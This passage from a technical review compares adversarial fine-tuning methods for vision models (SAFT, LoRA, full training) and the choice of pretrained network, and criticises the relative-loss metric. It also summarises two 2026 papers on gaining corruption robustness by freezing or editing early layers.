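| SAFT | 82.6 | 44.4 | 74.0 | 70.0 | 58.8 |

(The paper misprints full training's CINIC-10 figure as 00.11. The 60.1 here follows from the relative loss printed beside it.)

On ViT-B, SAFT beat LoRA on every measure and was slightly more accurate than full training under attack, but full training was more accurate on clean, corrupted and naturally shifted images. SAFT did best on images that were both shifted and attacked. On attacked CIFAR-10.1 images, for example, it scored 28.2%, compared with 25.1% for full training and 27.1% for LoRA. On the two other transformers tested, SAFT was one to two points behind full training under PGD and about five points behind on clean images.

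None of the three adversarially trained models was worth using for corruptions alone. The model without adversarial training beat them by more than ten points on CIFAR-10-C, and on a corrupted version of the 200-class TinyImageNet it scored 51.8%, against 28.0% for full training. The perturbation radius was 8/255. Kireev and colleagues had also found no benefit on corrupted images at that radius, so a smaller one might do better.

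The paper also reports relative loss, the share of its clean accuracy that a model loses under a shift:

relative loss = (clean accuracy − shifted accuracy) / clean accuracy

SAFT beats full training by this measure on CINIC-10, with 28.8% against 29.3%, although it classifies fewer of the pictures correctly. Corrupted CIFAR-100 pictures show how misleading the measure can be:

| Training | Clean (%) | Corrupted (%) | Relative loss (%) |
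|---|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 86.1 | 68.5 | 20.4 |
| Full | 64.1 | 52.9 | 17.6 |
| LoRA | 60.8 | 50.2 | 17.4 |
| SAFT | 62.6 | 52.0 | 17.0 |

The model without adversarial training has the worst relative loss, but it is over 15 points more accurate on the corrupted pictures than any of the others. LoRA has a better relative loss than full training but is less accurate in both columns. A weaker model already gets many of the difficult pictures wrong before any corruption, and the easier ones it gets right are probably less affected by corruption. Relative mCE made perceptual adversarial training look better than it was for much the same reason.

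### Which pretrained model to start from

The choice of pretrained model can matter more than the choice between full and sparse updates. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* fine-tunes 40 networks with between 5 and 90 million parameters on six datasets, the largest of which has only about 6,900 training images. It trains each network with both ordinary adversarial training and TRADES, using a ten-step search for adversarial perturbations within a radius of 4/255. The three training schedules are 50 epochs on all the weights, five epochs on all the weights, and 50 epochs on the last layer alone.

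The score adds up accuracy on the guide's five kinds of test across the six datasets, so the maximum is 30. The best result was 19.8, from a large ConvNeXt pretrained on the labels of ImageNet-22K and fine-tuned with TRADES for 50 epochs. Several choices made a large difference:

- With ordinary adversarial training in place of TRADES, the same network scored 16.0.
- The best medium-sized network scored 16.5 and the best small one 15.8.
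- The best score after five epochs was 7.7, and the best from training only the last layer was 9.1.
- Networks that had already been adversarially trained on ImageNet took the top three places in both restricted schedules, but the best of them came only ninth after 50 full epochs.

The five-epoch schedule amounted to only about five updates on the flower dataset, because the batch size was 1,042 and the dataset has 1,020 training pictures. A developer with a small dataset should count updates rather than epochs before giving up on a short schedule.

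Training only the last layer saves less time than expected, because each of the ten search steps still has to carry gradients back to the pixels through the whole network. Last-layer results predicted the 50-epoch results better than the five-epoch results did, so this method may help narrow a list of candidates. Each configuration had a tuning budget of 140 minutes regardless of network size, so more settings could be tested on small networks, and the advantage of large ones may be understated.

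### Robustness to corruptions without a search

Two papers from one group in August 2026 leave out the adversarial search. In *Robustness Emerges Early in Training Dynamics, but Is Not Preserved*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) compared a network's internal features on clean and corrupted images throughout training. In the early layers, the two sets of features were most alike near the start and then drifted apart. They propose two remedies. One freezes the early layers after a few epochs. The other saves an early copy of those layers, restores it later, and then continues training them at a very low learning rate.

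On ImageNet-C, freezing raised a ResNet-50's accuracy from 39.2% to 42.5%, and restoring raised it to 43.1%. Both usually lowered clean accuracy. For a network trained with label smoothing, which softens the target labels, freezing lowered mCE from 75.2 to 72.7 and clean accuracy from 76.6% to 74.5%. For one trained with AugMix, freezing did not reduce clean accuracy, but it lowered mCE only from 71.7 to 70.8.

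The explanation for the gains is less certain than the gains themselves. When the researchers varied the freezing point from epoch 0 to epoch 40, freezing the layers earlier gave slightly better robustness. Layers frozen at epoch 0 still have their random starting weights, so they have learned nothing that later training could destroy. Part of the benefit may come from preventing the early layers from fitting fine detail.

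The other paper, *Suppress and Diversify* by Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), edits the first layers directly. Early in training, the method measures how much each filter's output changes when an image is corrupted. It keeps the more stable half of the filters and replaces the rest with shuffled and flipped copies of that half before standard training continues. ResNet-50's mCE improved from 76.7 to 72.4, but its clean accuracy fell from 75.7% to 74.5%. The measurement ran in only a few epochs and added about a third of a second to a 2,294-second epoch. The method barely helped a small vision transformer, whose mCE on corrupted ImageNet-100 images went from 76.2 to 76.1.

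Results in real fog, rain, snow and darkness were mixed. Each network labeled every pixel of a street scene and was scored by the overlap between predicted and true regions. The filter method changed the six networks' average scores by between −0.3 and +3.8 points. GCNet gained the most, rising from 36.3 to 40.1. But in the group's other paper, the unmodified GCNet scored 38.9 on the same dataset, so differences between training runs may account for much of that gain.

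Both methods take far less compute than adversarial training for someone about to train a convolutional network who worries mainly about noise and blur. The freezing paper reports no training times, but its method needs no extra passes. Both methods intervene early in training, so a developer who has only the final weights would have to repeat the pretraining, which takes far more compute than a few epochs of adversarial fine-tuning. Their main results also come from networks trained from scratch.
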